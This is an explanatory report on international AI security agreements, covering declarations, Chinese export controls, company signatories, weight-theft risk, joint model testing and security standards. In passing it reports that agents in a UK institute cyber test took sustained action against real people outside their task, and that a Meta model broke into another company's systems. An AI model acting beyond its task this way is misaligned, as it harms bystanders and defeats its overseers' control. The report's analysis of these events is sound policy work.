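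| Term | What it includes | Harm that the signers want to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive technology | Software, knowledge, materials, components and other goods, with the inputs and factories needed to make them | Theft, illicit transfer or hostile acquisition that gives a large military or intelligence advantage, creates undue economic leverage, or threatens national or economic security |
| Critical infrastructure | Ports, transport, communications, logistics, energy and computing networks, and the digital platforms that manage them | Disruption, damage, hostile control or exposure of data that seriously harms the economy or essential services |

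Model weights easily fit the first definition. They can be seen as software or knowledge, and a hostile state that stole the weights of a model skilled at cyberattacks could gain a military advantage. The summary does not mention weights by name, so this is an interpretation that some signers may not have intended. If it is right, ten governments have agreed that stolen weights would be a shared security problem, which is more than governments agreed to at Bletchley or New Delhi.

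The declaration does much less to make theft harder. Its signers call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technology from undue access, influence or control. A country without a rule on the security of model weights has no such rule to enforce, so a developer there could keep its best model on a badly protected server without causing its government to break the declaration.

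The second definition comes closer to a data security commitment than anything in the Paris Call or the New Delhi Declaration, since the signers treat the unauthorised exposure of data as a harm. But it refers to data "flowing through" infrastructure, which would probably include a customer's prompt on its way to a data centre but might not include a training set in a developer's storage. The threshold is also high, as it would be hard to argue that a leak of one clinic's patient records had damaged a country's essential services, even if it seriously harmed the patients.

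The signers want working groups to turn these principles into cooperation. According to MakhanaMornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the declaration proposed five subjects:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important industries
- supply-chain cooperation across the whole range of AI technology
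- safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains
- the security and resilience of AI

The last group would be the natural place to discuss a common level of protection for model weights. The first could instead weaken existing rules, because a government that wanted other members to drop disclosure rules for training data could call them obstacles to innovation. Both points are guesses, since the signers had only proposed the groups.

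Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no treaty-like duties, tariffs or trade bans. Any specific measures depend on later decisions. The declaration does not list forbidden suppliers, and signing it gave India no investment, contract or automatic access to controlled technology. On the six questions, it does better than New Delhi on what the signers want to protect, but no better on who checks compliance or what happens after a breach.

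American funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the announcement was not an appropriation, and could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. A Senate committee has asked the department for a strategy on the initiative, but the request appears in explanatory material that is not itself law.

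Pax Pass, a cargo-checking platform that Helberg announced in June, is an example of what the group's interest in data could mean in practice. In August the department invited bids for what appears to be the same scheme under the name Silicon Highway. It would start in Panama and combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, so that AI could pick out risky shipments and speed the rest through. Companies had eight days to apply. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing gave the estimated total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times says that this discrepancy needs explaining but that it does not prove the money was missing.

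Such a system would record in detail who sends AI chips to whom. Bureaucracy Times asks who could see the data, how a company could correct an error, and what would happen to firms that did not qualify as trusted shippers. Because the declaration expresses concern about exposed data, its signers have good reason to settle these questions before the system starts, though they have no duty to.

### China's objection and its own controls

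The Chinese foreign ministry objected to the declaration the day after the signing. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that a ministry spokesperson called AI the common property of humanity and said countries should not divide it along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) was harsher, accusing the signers of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain".

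The charge of exclusivity is partly fair. The United States convenes the group, and countries were asked in a letter to choose sides, which is hard to describe as inclusive. "Blockading" overstates what the text does, since it does not name China or set up joint export restrictions against it. But the signers refer to economic coercion and "non-market" practices, phrases that American officials commonly use about China, and they could agree on restrictions later.

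China has a rival organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reports that the EU had received no formal invitation to join WAICO as of 23 October 2026. This may be only because WAICO is new and expects countries to apply. Even so, the lack of an invitation makes Beijing's complaint about exclusive groups slightly less persuasive in Brussels.

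On 16 October 2026 Beijing also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

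The draft already affects companies. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). A named authority backs this requirement, which makes it firmer than anything China has promised in a summit declaration.

The controls would give Chinese weights limited protection. Deploying a model overseas usually means putting a copy of its weights on a foreign server, so the government would decide which models may leave the country and perhaps on what conditions. A licensing requirement would not stop a spy from copying the weights from a server in Hangzhou. The controls also would not prevent distillation, because the exemption for websites and programming interfaces leaves foreign customers free to collect a model's answers.

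Chinese restrictions on moving AI models abroad could also aggravate the dispute over where users' data goes. A company that cannot put a restricted model in a German data centre can still serve German customers from China, but only by sending their prompts there. Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google over such transfers. A rule meant to keep technology in China could therefore leave some Chinese services without a lawful way to reach European users, though its drafters may not have intended this. Open models would avoid the problem because anyone can run them locally.

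China describes AI as a shared good, which matches the declarations it has signed. Those declarations are broad and require little of their signatories. Its export draft shows a different concern, which is to keep control of valuable technology. China resembles the United States in this respect, probably more than either government would admit.

The two governments can sign a text together when they want to. Four days after the San Francisco signing, President Xi Jinping, President Trump and President Vladimir Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces. The declaration's four points cover UN reform, petroleum supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risks, but not AI. The three leaders committed their governments to a dialogue on reducing nuclear danger, which would have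 been an obvious model for a sentence on AI security.

### The EU and France

The European Commission wants reliable supplies of chips without giving up the EU's right to regulate. It signed the original Pax Silica declaration on 25 June 2026. Its stated reasons were more resilient supply chains, better coordination with trusted partners and new opportunities for European business (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Commission has confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to Euronews as cited by Tao. Reigner, an EU official involved in separate technology talks with Washington, told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

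Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions in the San Francisco text, to the word "superintelligence" and to risks to their regulatory autonomy. They wanted objective criteria for deciding which technologies are sensitive, because they feared that Washington could otherwise invoke supply-chain security to press for new restrictions at any time.

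They had in mind the rules the Biden administration drew up in 2025, which sorted countries into groups with different access to advanced AI chips and would have limited some EU members but not others. The Trump administration withdrew the rules before they took effect, but 观察者网 notes that they had already shown how an American security measure could divide the EU's single market. A definition that includes any technology giving "undue economic leverage", which could cover Dutch machines for making advanced chips, would not reassure a government that remembered this.

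The Trump administration wanted the text to refer to "super intelligence", and the Commission asked for a note explaining that the EU understood this to mean artificial intelligence. The wording mattered because EU law has detailed duties for AI and none for super intelligence, so a new term could leave lawyers arguing about whether the text and EU law cover the same systems. The final version keeps "super intelligence" and adds a footnote saying that, for some participants, the two terms mean the same thing.

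The EU did not sign on 15 November. Member states had authorised the Commission to negotiate only on 11 November, and it did not get authority to sign in time. The US government expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign that week. The EU's absence therefore reflects slow procedure at least as much as disagreement, and Chinese commentators would be overstating that disagreement if they presented the absence as a rejection.

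France has been more openly hostile. It described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to Euronews as cited by Tao, and argued that the initiative conflicts with the EU's goal of relying less on foreign suppliers. Tao's article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the dispute, but the French argument is serious. Europe already relies on American companies for advanced chips, cloud computing and large models, and joining an American-led group could deepen that reliance even if it made supplies safer.

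French policy combines safety diplomacy with efforts to build up European industry. President Macron gathered signatures for the Paris Call on 9 November, and on 2 December his office published the similarly named *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (Élysée, 2026). The same day, it announced EFAI, a public-private initiative to advance European research in "sovereign" AI. According to EconoTimes, the EU plans up to seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) and expects to choose in early 2027 which groups will build them.

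France's interests may help explain why the Paris Call has no clause on weights, though this is speculative. Its leading developer, Mistral, built its reputation partly on models that anyone can download, and France does not want safety rules to protect the lead of American companies that keep their models closed. In the Dutch government's copy, the developers acknowledge the risk from people removing a model's safeguards, but in the same sentence stress "preserving the benefits of open-weight development". A clause limited to unreleased weights would not have threatened those benefits, and France could have proposed one without harming Mistral, which had already accepted such a clause at Seoul.

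### Britain, India and countries looking for access

The United Kingdom signs more of these texts than its public statements suggest. In February 2025 it refused to endorse the Paris summit statement, partly because the text dealt too little with national security, and three days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It has since signed all four texts in the table above. Only the San Francisco Declaration addresses the theft of technology, and it contains no actions for developers to take.

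One explanation is that the UK pursues security through its institute's work with developers and its intelligence ties with the United States, and signs declarations to stay on good terms with everyone. Japan's record looks similar. The two are the only governments that signed both November texts, one without the United States and one led by it. Neither has publicly explained why it signed both, so the motive is an inference, but France and the United States are asking for so little that a medium-sized AI power gains little by choosing between them.

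India's three signatures of 2026 are harder to reconcile, because the host of a summit open to all has also joined a group that China calls exclusive. Both the United States and China endorsed the result of the New Delhi summit. On its sidelines India joined Pax Silica (Lokmat Times, 2026), and nine months later it signed the San Francisco Declaration. The three texts arguably do not conflict, since none is binding, and the New Delhi text is about spreading AI while the other two are about protecting supplies.

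India's interest in access to computing power probably explains all three. It wants affordable computing power for itself and other developing countries, and the United States controls much of the supply. The Carnegie Endowment describes early confusion in India about the group's purpose. Some commentators saw it as a semiconductor partnership, and others as a club whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. According to Carnegie, the State Department consistently said the group was mainly about AI. If the commentators who worried about chokepoints are right, India has an even stronger reason to be a member, because countries outside the group would be the first to come under pressure.

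India has been less willing to let others make rules about data. It refused to join the Osaka Track on data flows in 2019 and still requires payment data to be stored locally. The reported San Francisco text does not call for any change to these policies. Given that record, India might well have refused to sign the declaration if it had included a clause on free data flows.

The United Arab Emirates openly wants a say in American controls. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners had to be part of the process so that countries applied similar standards, instead of having "something that gets imposed". The Gulf states have money and energy for data centres but depend on American chips to fill them. A common security standard would give them a way to qualify for those chips, and they may be more willing to accept strict rules on guarding model weights than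 their silence on the subject suggests.

Poorer countries have less to bargain with. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to join Pax Silica in June, and Sierra Leone is the only African government on the Paris Call. Joining can also be unpopular at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that as ten governments signed in San Francisco, tens of thousands of people in the Philippines were protesting against the alliance and a planned technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The declaration is about safe ports and trusted suppliers, but the hub would occupy land where people live.

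Developing countries differ on data and security. India wants control over its data and access to chips, the Emirates want a place in the system of controls, and Costa Rica has proposed compatible incident reporting at the UN. Few of them have a frontier developer, so a duty to guard model weights would place no burden on most of them. They also have little reason to push for it unless a powerful supplier makes it a condition of access.

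### Which companies signed which text

Companies have been as selective as governments. Mascellino reported that President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a safety accord on "super intelligence" on 29 September 2026. Six weeks later, nine companies were on the Dutch government's list of Paris Call signatories, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had signed both agreements.

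The table covers the nine companies on the two lists that had also signed the Seoul commitments, so it omits Hugging Face, an American signer of the Paris Call. The EU code column uses the list of signers that the European Commission published in August 2025.

| Company | EU code of practice | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
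| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta | Declined | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes |

The other signers of the Paris Call are Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia. The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 have no column because reports conflict on whether they have any signatories.

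### Why companies sign selectively

Cost explains very little about which companies signed the Paris Call. The developers' firmest promises in it are to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting the models down. Google and Meta did not sign, though they could pay for this far more easily than Synthesia or Black Forest Labs, which did. Google had also accepted more expensive duties under the EU code.

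Legal exposure better explains why Meta didn't sign. When it declined the EU code in July 2025, it said the code created legal uncertainty for developers. The Paris Call could raise a similar worry, because the policy makers who signed it recognise a need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". Meta may not have wanted to be associated with that statement after its model broke into another company's systems in August. However, OpenAI and Anthropic signed even though they had disclosed similar incidents.

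The antitrust suit of 18 September also does little to explain which companies signed which agreements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all defendants, and all three signed the White House accord eleven days later. Their lawyers may have thought an agreement with the president was safer than one among competitors, but that would not explain why two of the three later signed in Paris.

The Paris Call explicitly defends open-weight development, and Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face all signed it. The first two publish model weights, and Hugging Face hosts models published by other developers, so companies with open-weight models were not avoiding the call as a group. Nvidia also publishes some of its models' weights but did not sign, so it must have had a reason other than its open-weight models or not been invited.

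Relations with Washington fit more of the pattern. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump and then did not sign the French text, which the US government had not signed either. Nvidia needs American permission to export its most advanced chips to some countries, so it has particular reason for caution. But Microsoft signed only in Paris, and Anthropic signed there even though the administration had put export controls on its models. Pressure from Washington may have influenced some companies, but it did not prevent others from signing, and none of the four that didn't sign in Paris has said that it played a part.

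Who was invited may matter as much as any of these motives. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the Élysée meeting, and the home governments of several smaller signers also took part: France for Mistral, Canada for Cohere and, later, the United Kingdom for Synthesia. Without a list of the companies that Macron's office approached, a blank in the last column of the table could mean that a company objected, was held up by its lawyers or was never invited.

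## How the gaps affect coordination

The lack of common rules on security and data could make it harder for governments and companies to cooperate, though they can still do so. One developer with poor security can undo the precautions others take. A testing institute may not trust its partners with a model it has borrowed, and a company may face conflicting demands from two governments. These are good arguments, but there is less evidence of actual harm than a reader might expect from them.

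### The weakest holder

Suppose six developers have models of similar ability, and each has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that none are stolen is 0.95^6, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 26%. For n developers that each face a probability p, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance of theft at each developer | Chance of at least one theft |
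|---|---|
| 5% at all six | 26% |
| 5% at five, 20% at one | 38% |
| 1% at five, 20% at one | 24% |
| 1% at five, 5% at one | 10% |
| 1% at all six | 6% |

These percentages are illustrative, because the real ones are unknown. Five companies with excellent security and one with poor security are together almost as exposed as six with mediocre security. In the second row, lowering the weakest company's risk to 5% would reduce the total risk from 38% to 26%. To get slightly below 26% without improving the weakest company, the other five would each have to cut their risk by four-fifths.

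This is a strong argument for a common minimum level of security. The Seoul commitments do not provide one because each company sets its own level. Companies also have too little incentive to create a common minimum themselves, because each developer pays the whole cost of its security while everyone benefits when a model isn't stolen.

The formula assumes that thefts are independent, which they probably are not. Developers share some cloud providers, chip makers and contractors. For example, the testing company Irregular was involved in both the Anthropic and the Meta incidents of 2026. If the only way in were a flaw shared by all six developers, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 5% instead of 26%, but the thief could take all six models at once. With independent thefts, the chance of losing all six in a year is about one in 64 million. The average number of stolen models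 is 0.3 a year in both cases, so correlation makes years with thefts rarer but increases the number of models stolen in those years.

If five companies improve their defences, spies may target the sixth instead. If this raised the sixth company's risk from 20% to 30%, the total risk would be 33%, which is higher than when all six had mediocre defences.

Some models are also more worth stealing than others. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A stolen frontier model may therefore be better at cyber tasks than freely available models for only about half a year, and a thief would gain little there by stealing from a developer that is already that far behind. If the sixth company's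 model were worth a tenth as much as each of the others, the five careful companies would account for most of the expected loss despite their 1% risk.

The closest documented case is the 2023 leak of Meta's model weights, which no other developer's security could have prevented or reversed. The leak is weak evidence of harm because Meta later chose to publish the weights of its flagship models.

### How government institutes test models together

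Each additional holder of a model copy adds to the risk, including a government institute that borrows it for testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members that run such institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports three published joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and none since. The United States did not take part in the third.

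The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes how the nine participants divided that third test. Singapore led the part on whether AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. This part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. France and Kenya contributed new tasks, and six members translated the material and graded the results in their own languages. The UK led the part on hacking ability. Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU ran two open models with the same starting settings, then each varied different settings to see which affected the results. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts.

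The participants therefore shared tasks, translations, grades and transcripts, but little sensitive information. They took tasks from public benchmarks, which are sets of test problems that anyone can use. The hacking test used open models, and the published account identifies all the models only by letter. The institutes say they focused on methods because testing agents is still a young science. Whatever the reason, such an exercise requires much less trust than testing an unreleased model with secret questions about biological weapons.

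One finding suggests that partners could not easily protect sensitive material by exchanging only scores. The institutes used two AI models to grade the agents, and the models disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. An institute that wants to rely on a partner's results therefore has to read at least some of the transcripts, which may be the most sensitive part of a dangerous test.

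The network has made little progress on rules for handling such material. In February 2026 it still listed what to share as an open question, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network's first best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises testers to keep full logs of a model's inputs and outputs but has no rules on who may read the logs or how to store them securely. The guide also excludes tests that try to break a model's safeguards, and logs from those tests could show attackers how to do so.

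Canada's institute has gone further in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of the country's industry department, ISED. The post recommends giving the public, trusted bodies and developers different amounts of detail. For a test about weapons, the public might learn how the testers built their set of questions but not see the questions. A tester could share working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards with the developer or other members of the network, if it did so securely. The post does not specify what counts as secure or how a new member would earn that trust.

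*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a narrower role for the network. The British and American institutes would share testing standards, software and definitions of incidents with all members, but not model weights, access to unreleased models or pre-release test results. They might still share these with a few close allies. The main reason is that many developers give institutes access voluntarily and could stop if their secrets leaked. The published joint tests are roughly consistent with this advice.

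Developers have some reason to be cautious about lending their models to testers. In August 2026, the UK institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. It had resumed most testing by 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident concerned the agents' behaviour rather than the security of a developer's secrets, but a company deciding whether to lend out a model would reasonably ask about both. None of the AI agreements sets a security standard for testers, so developers must judge each institute for themselves.

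Testers need confidentiality too. A developer that sees an institute's test questions could train its next model on them, and a high score would then mean little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect neither side well enough and protect testers particularly poorly.

### When two governments want the same model first

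In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that its stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* that the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before news of the request broke.

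Neither demand was legally binding, since the British tests are voluntary and the White House had only made a request. But a company with a fixed launch date could not easily satisfy both. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron 2, plans to release Heron 3 on 1 March, and each government needs three weeks to test it. If they test at the same time, Larkfield must hand over the model by 8 February. If the Americans test first and the British follow, Larkfield must hand it over by 18 January. If all ten members of the network insisted on taking turns, testing would last 30 weeks, and a free model might match Heron 3 by then.

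The White House soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October, citing the Telegraph, that American developers could again give the UK institute early access. This restored an informal arrangement that the White House could interrupt again. A shared standard for storing models would probably not have prevented the dispute, because the White House's stated concern was the security of American systems, not British storage. An agreed timetable for testing might have helped more.

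Other demands add to a company's work without conflicting. The Straits Times reported that President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The EU and California already have their own reporting rules. A company could satisfy all of them with one report that meets the earliest deadline and includes everything each authority requires. This costs money, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small one.

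Strict data localisation could contradict security rules because it increases the number of copies of a model's weights that a developer has to guard. Suppose one country's security rule allowed a developer to keep the weights only at a single heavily guarded site, while another country's privacy law required local processing of prompts. The developer would have to offer a different model in the second country or leave that market. These rules are hypothetical, but milder versions could force a similar choice.

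Thurnherr argues that sharing standards would reduce such conflicts and give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. But some duplication is useful, because if all the institutes used the same methods, they could all miss the same danger. A common rule should therefore probably be stricter about security and scheduling than about the tests themselves.

### Cooperation without common rules

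Governments have often cooperated on AI security without first agreeing on common rules. In November 2023, without a treaty or shared law, cyber agencies from 18 countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States, published joint guidelines for developing AI systems securely.

The testing institutes have also worked in pairs. Singapore and South Korea followed the network's third joint test with their own study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They tested whether agents would mishandle sensitive data during 12 routine tasks, such as adding a new employee to a company's systems. The study focused on agents that leak data while trying to be helpful, so it needed no attacker. The British and American institutes have written a joint paper on analysing test logs. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, Canada's institute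 signed a partnership with the British one in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend.

The United States has also remained active in the network despite rejecting global governance of AI. The US institute hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. NIST, which houses the institute, says it will use the network's discussions to advocate for American interests and rigorous measurement (NIST, 2026). Common interests were evidently enough for this kind of work.

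Informal cooperation can also move faster than a negotiation. On 12 October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced that it would work with developers and others on security practices that could later become formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not trying to impose requirements. Developers may share more with an institute that cannot punish them, though they can ignore its advice.

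These examples are evidence against the claim that gaps in the agreements prevent cooperation, but they are weaker evidence on whether common rules would allow more of it. Most of them involve friendly governments working with material that would do limited damage if it leaked. China was not among the 18 countries and is not a member of the testing network. The White House interrupted the most valuable kind of cooperation, British access to unreleased American models.

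The harm is also hard to measure, because a joint test that officials never proposed leaves no record. The DFRLab commentary on the New Delhi summit warns that AI initiatives may develop in isolation, but it does not identify a project that failed for this reason. It is reasonable to conclude that the gaps make sensitive cooperation slower and less reliable, but not that they have generally stopped governments from working together.

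### Whether secrecy makes rivals more suspicious

Stronger security could make an agreement between rivals harder. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the training of dangerous models. China would want evidence that American developers were complying, but inspectors who could see what a company was training might also learn how it trained its models, or how to steal the weights. If the company kept the inspectors out, China might assume the company was cheating.

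Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promises, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Better technology does not necessarily solve this problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a tool that helps inspectors observe an opponent may also help them prepare for a war with it.

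*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists model weights, algorithms, training data and users' data as things an inspector could expose at an AI developer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats well-resourced states as the main threat to compliance. The inspectors' own government may therefore be one of the attackers a developer most needs to keep out.

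Good security also removes an unofficial source of reassurance. A government whose spies can read a rival developer's files has some idea of what the developer is doing. If the developer reaches the highest security levels, the spies may lose that access, and an agreed way to check the developer's activities will become more important to the government. Leaving the files poorly protected would be a bad solution because spies or criminals could steal the model weights.

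The argument is weaker if a developer can protect its weights without hiding everything else. It could disclose how much computing power it uses, which attackers its defences are meant to stop and how many serious incidents it has had, while keeping the weights on an isolated network. Isolation might make inspections easier to accept, because inspectors could enter the rest of a data centre without getting near the weights. The clauses on model weights in the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima Code neither call for nor forbid disclosures designed to reassure a rival state.

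Poor security can also cause suspicion. If China promised not to use a certain model for cyberattacks but could not keep the model's weights secret, the United States might have to worry about everyone who could have stolen a copy. After an attack, it might not be able to tell whether China had broken its promise or a thief had used the model. Stronger protection would then make the agreement easier to trust.

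This reasoning comes mainly from arms control, because rival governments have not yet agreed to inspect each other's AI developers. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that arms control offers useful methods for dealing with the trade-off but cautions against taking the comparison too far. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could badly hurt the other. A government that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly on power may not want such a balance, and seeing inside its rival's data centres would not change that.

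## Shared standards and ways to check compliance

Many rival governments accept each other's test certificates for products such as telecoms equipment, which lets their regulators rely on checks made abroad. Rival governments have not agreed to inspect each other's AI developers, and nobody yet issues a certificate that shows how well a company protects a frontier model's weights. Most of the standards bodies' work so far is about more ordinary AI systems.

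### From a promise to a certificate

The companies at the Seoul summit promised "robust" controls for unreleased weights. Before a foreign regulator could rely on that promise, someone would have to write a requirement, turn it into a technical specification, devise a way to audit it, and persuade other countries to recognise the result.

The requirement might be that no employee can open a model's weights alone. The specification would explain how to meet it, for example by requiring two named people to approve each access request and the system to record both approvals in a log that neither can edit. Under the audit method, the auditor would pick 50 requests from the past year, check that each has two approvals, and try to open the weights with only one.

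Details such as a sample size of 50 can change an audit's result. If a company handled 2,000 requests in a year and 40 lacked a second approval, an auditor who checks 50 at random has about a 36% chance of finding none of the 40. Checking 200 cuts that chance to less than 2%. Without an agreed sample size, two honest auditors could apply the same requirement to the same company and reach different conclusions.

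Getting governments to accept each other's security certificates may be the hardest step. About 30 countries, including the United States, Japan and India, do this for products such as firewalls and smart cards under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. Since 2014 they have mostly limited it to fairly basic levels of testing or to tests they designed together. China is not a member. If governments treated model weights the same way, they might accept a foreign certificate for protection against ordinary criminals but insist on their own checks for protection against spies.

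### How far the existing standards have got

| Candidate | Subject | Stage | Audit method | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Basic security of AI models and systems | European Standard by January 2026 | Guidance on putting it into practice | National standards bodies across Europe adopt it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI risks | Published in 2023 | Accredited certification, with rules for auditors since 2025 | Many countries accept the certificates |
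| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks on AI systems | Draft went to a vote in 2025 | None, because it is guidance | None |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Data quality for machine learning | Five main parts, published in 2024 and 2025 | Part 3 has requirements that an auditor can check | No common scheme |
| CEN and CENELEC standards for the AI Act | High-risk uses of AI | Drafts, with a target of late 2026 | Assessment procedures in the Act | Across the EU, once the Commission cites them |
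| Work on security level 5 (SL5) | The most capable states | Early recommendations | None | None |

ETSI is a European standards body for telecommunications with members around the world. Its baseline started as a British code of practice in January 2025, became an ETSI specification that April, and was a full European Standard within a year. That is fast for a standards body, probably because the British government had already written most of the text. The baseline's 13 principles range from designing a system securely to disposing of its data.

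The ETSI baseline is more specific about training data than the Hiroshima Code. Developers must document how they obtained data from public sources, and the records should include the web address and the date of collection. A developer that learned of a poisoned web page could then check whether it had trained on that page. The baseline is weaker on model weights, which must have "proportionate" protection where they could be confidential. That word leaves a company about as much room as "appropriate" does in the Hiroshima Code. Because the baseline has to suit a hospital running a chatbot as well as a frontier developer, a company could meet it without being able to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its weights.

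The only candidate that has completed all four steps is ISO/IEC 42001, from the two main international standards organisations. Auditors can certify a company under it, and Anthropic announced such a certificate in January 2025. But the standard covers whether a company has an orderly process for managing AI risks. A company could identify weight theft as a risk, assign someone to it, review it every year and still have weak defences. ISO/IEC 27090 deals directly with attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data, but it is only guidance, so auditors cannot certify a company against it.

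The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers the quality of data for machine learning, with measures such as accuracy and completeness that help a developer decide whether data suits a task. A collection of pirated novels could score well on these measures, because they don't cover whether the developer had the right to use the data.

In 2023 the European Commission asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the AI Act, including one on cybersecurity and one on the quality and governance of datasets. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the part of the Act it covers. This gives companies a stronger reason to adopt these standards than they have to adopt any other candidate in the table.

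However, these standards support the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices. Developers of frontier models rely on the code of practice until someone writes standards for them. CEN and CENELEC also missed their original April 2025 deadline and later aimed for the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, partly because the standards were not ready. Governments that tie an AI agreement to a future standard risk a similar delay.

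Work on SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is the least developed. The SL5 Task Force, an American group, has published early recommendations. Much of SL5 consists of physical measures, such as isolated networks and supervised rooms, that are hard to add to a finished data centre. Developers therefore need at least a rough specification years before they need the protection.

Companies are also proposing technical parts of such a system. OPAQUE, a security company, has released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, which is meant to lock weights to approved hardware. In such schemes, the weights stay encrypted until a check confirms the chip's identity and software, so a thief who copied the file could not use it elsewhere. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead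 of real chips. The demonstration therefore shows what the records would look like, but little about how well the standard would protect the weights.

### The OECD reporting scheme

The G7 governments promised to develop ways of monitoring the Hiroshima Code, and the OECD launched a reporting scheme for it in February 2025. Any organisation that develops advanced AI can take part by answering a public questionnaire. The first 20 reports appeared that April. Participants included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NEC, several small firms and a preparatory school. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part.

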